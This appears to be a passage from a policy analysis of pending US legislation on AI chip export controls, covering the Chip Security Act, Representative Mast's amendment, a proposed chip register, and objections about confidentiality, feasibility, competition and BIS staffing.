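Congress was close to passing new chip controls in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to put three bills in the annual defense package: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act, and the Match Act on chipmaking equipment. People familiar with the talks told her the bills had changed little and the text could come out within days. Both chambers still had to pass the package.

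In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the bills were expected to enter a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill. A week later the House passed its own version by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Kasanmascheff notes that the House version had no comparable chip provisions. By November, the Senate version included all three bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

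The Chip Security Act would require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-center chips sent abroad. Huizenga (2026) offered a full text in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The mechanism could be part of the chip, but it could also be a periodic audit at the buyer's site, a location check using a trusted server, or a regular statement by an approved company that it still has all its chips.

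The text allows Commerce to keep a record of covered chips, including each chip's location and current end user, but doesn't require it to. Commerce may also verify where the chips are and who owns them, and require information from anyone involved in their design, manufacture, sale, physical security or export. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) found the same optional record in the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March. Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that the record should be mandatory because it would help with current enforcement and later with checking an international treaty.

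If Commerce did create the record, it would have better information on where chips are than any current system provides, but it would still need CUESS to know how many more chips BIS had authorized. Huizenga's wording could also leave gaps:

- Commerce could demand data about chips "being exported". Whether that includes chips exported years ago is unclear, although the power to verify location does cover them.
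- The section's requirements wouldn't apply to chips in the United States, so the record couldn't supply the US half of the 50 percent test.
- Companies that only make chips for others, such as TSMC, would be exempt from the security mechanism requirements. Commerce might still be able to ask them for production data.

Successive versions of the bill also weakened the duty to report missing chips. Under the version introduced in the Senate, Commerce would have had 180 days to require license holders to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user. Under the March version, Commerce had a year to issue a rule requiring reports when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip hadn't been diverted. Under Huizenga's text, the rule "may" require those reports.

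Even if the president signed Huizenga's version on December 31, 2026, Commerce would have until July 29, 2027, to report to Congress on possible mechanisms, until September 27 to propose a rule and until the end of the year to finish it. Commerce could waive any requirement if it found that the requirement unduly burdened US competitiveness and was inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers hadn't solved the problem of competing foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

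### Representative Mast's amendment

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) proposed giving Congress information before BIS approves a sale, whereas the Chip Security Act deals with chips after export. The amendment covers buyers located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba or North Korea, or with an ultimate parent there, and allows other arms-embargoed countries to be added. It would therefore count sales to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, which many country totals miss.

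At least 30 days before approving a license, BIS would have to send the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee the application and the proposed license, including the quantity, the ECCN, the chip's technical parameters, the end user and every condition. The period would be 60 days for anything BIS sent between July 10 and September 7, which covers Congress's summer break. Congress could stop the sale with a joint resolution, but the president could veto it, so opponents would usually need a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

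The committees could add up the notices themselves, but they would get only the number of chips proposed for export, because BIS might reduce a quantity or abandon a license after sending the notice. They would not know how many chips had shipped unless BIS also reported deliveries.

One of the certifications would make a running total almost unavoidable. BIS would have to certify that each license wouldn't harm the US lead over the buyer's country in "total nationally-installed processing power capacity". To support that claim, it would need to estimate how many chips the United States has and how many China has, including smuggled and domestically made ones. A register could supply the number of legally exported chips, which might be the most precise part of the estimate.

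On its first day, the amendment would also end every existing license for covered chips to these buyers, and BIS would have to deny new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress an AI strategy. In the hypothetical ledger with 150,000 chips authorized and 10,000 shipped, staff would mark the remaining 140,000 as expired and keep the 10,000 in the shipped total.

BIS would have to permanently deny licenses for chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and for much weaker chips that companies first marketed after January 1, 2026. An H200, which has a TPP of 15,832, could still qualify for a license, while a new chip with a TPP of 5,000 would not. The register would need each model's first marketing date to show which rule applied.

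Mast would exempt "trusted" US companies from some license requirements for chips they own and control abroad only if they kept at least half of their total computing power in the United States. A cloud company with 3 billion TPP could have at most 1.5 billion overseas. BIS can't check the split from export records alone, so the company would have to provide an annual audit or statement.

The final AI Overwatch Act may differ from this text. Eastland describes a version that would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. The Korea Times reports that the White House added the remote access provisions.

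### Objections

Chip companies don't want rivals to learn who buys their chips and how many. Export confidentiality law already covers license data, and Huizenga's text would extend the same protection to information collected under the Chip Security Act. That protection has limits. Congress published the China approvals in November, and under Mast's plan a joint resolution against a sale could name the buyer and quantity. Courts have also limited the secrecy of the ARCOS drug data. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled against a blanket order that had kept the data from newspapers, and a judge then released the records for 2006 through 2012. Companies can reasonably expect their current sales to stay confidential for now, but probably not permanently.

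A leak could cause worse harm than lost business. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers who broke a chip's security mechanism might locate chips in sensitive government and military systems, or disable them. Huizenga's text wouldn't apply to chips in the United States, but manufacturers might put the same software in every chip, so this doesn't fully answer the objection. The text does forbid reading the law as requiring a kill switch, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

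These risks come mostly from software on the chip. A register built from licenses, invoices and inspections wouldn't create them, though a central list of large data centers would still interest foreign spies. BIS could reduce the damage from a leak by recording only the city for most users and keeping street addresses and serial numbers in a separate file.

The government would intrude more on privacy if it also tracked how customers used the chips. Tang and Tran's working group considered a company that splits its work among about ten clusters to stay under a limit. Officials might have to lower the limit tenfold to catch it. Lowering the 12 million TPP limit on remote access that much would mean monitoring users of about 76 H200s, many of them ordinary businesses or researchers. A register of chips doesn't need data on how customers use them, and leaving it out would make the register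 easier to defend.

Industry also argues that tracking is impractical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites an MIT Technology Review interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him they could track chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Nvidia then announced on November 30 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location-tracking software. This makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend for its newer chips. A better argument is the burden on small resellers, which have fewer staff and little automated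 record-keeping.

The competition objection is harder to dismiss. Tang and Tran argue that more monitoring can push foreign buyers toward domestic chips, and that each added condition may shorten how long US companies have influence over China's AI industry. In China, Beijing's policy probably matters more than US monitoring. It was reportedly making some companies buy domestic chips in a 70:30 ratio as a condition for importing foreign ones, and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. BIS should be more careful about adding requirements in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, where buyers have more choice. Reports from the seller would put less pressure on those customers than software or inspections in their data centers.

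BIS may also lack the staff to run a register. In a July letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff. She asked how many employees had left BIS itself, where the loss could be larger or smaller.

Warren's letter puts the average processing time for a license at 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and the number of applications processed at 30,500, about 20 percent below the 2019–2023 average. A staff cut could explain the drop in volume. If Export Administration had also lost a fifth of its 218 positions, it would have about 174 people handling 175 applications each, almost exactly the 2023 workload. But Warren also cites reports that Jeffrey Kessler was holding up applications to review the documents himself, and more staff wouldn't fix that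 delay.

The register could save licensing officers some work, because they would no longer have to search old licenses to see what a buyer had received. But staff would first have to clean up four years of records. Without separate funding from Congress, BIS might move people from licensing to do the work. Even a legal duty to keep the register wouldn't guarantee that BIS did so. Warren's letter asks BIS for its 2024 annual report to Congress, which suggests that the committee hadn't received a report the law requires.

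### Records that companies keep

BIS could instead leave the detailed records with companies. Each seller and large data center would record every chip's serial number, owner and location in a standard format. It would send BIS quarterly totals by model, buyer and country, and provide the full file on request. BIS would need fewer staff and less storage, and one stolen database wouldn't expose the whole market.

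The pending bills already support some of this. Under Huizenga's, approved companies that keep continuous control of their chips could submit periodic statements that all of them are accounted for. Under Mast's, trusted companies would undergo annual audits. Nvidia's software would let the US government audit the location of chips that neoclouds run abroad, but the customer would have to keep the software running.

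On the quarterly ARCOS schedule, BIS might not learn about a shipment made on January 1 until April 15, 104 days later. A buyer could pass a limit and receive several more deliveries before anyone added up the totals. Monthly reports, or an immediate report for orders above 1,000 chips, would shorten the delay.

A company's records show only its own sales, so BIS would need a central ledger of licenses and totals even if companies kept the serial numbers. BIS would also have to require that records be preserved if a company goes bankrupt or is sold, and that companies keep them for longer than the usual five years, since a chip can outlast that.

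The most serious weakness is that companies would report on their own customers. At a December hearing, according to Eastland, Warren accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of lying about what he knew of chips reaching China. An accusation isn't proof, but a regulator can't rely only on records from a company with billions of dollars at stake. But Nvidia's own count at Megaspeed's sites revealed the gap of about 50,000 chips.

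BIS could begin with a central ledger of totals and leave the serial numbers with the companies. Each year it could draw 299 chips at random from the companies' files for inspectors to find. If the inspectors couldn't find several of these chips, BIS would have good grounds to require every company to send in its serial numbers.
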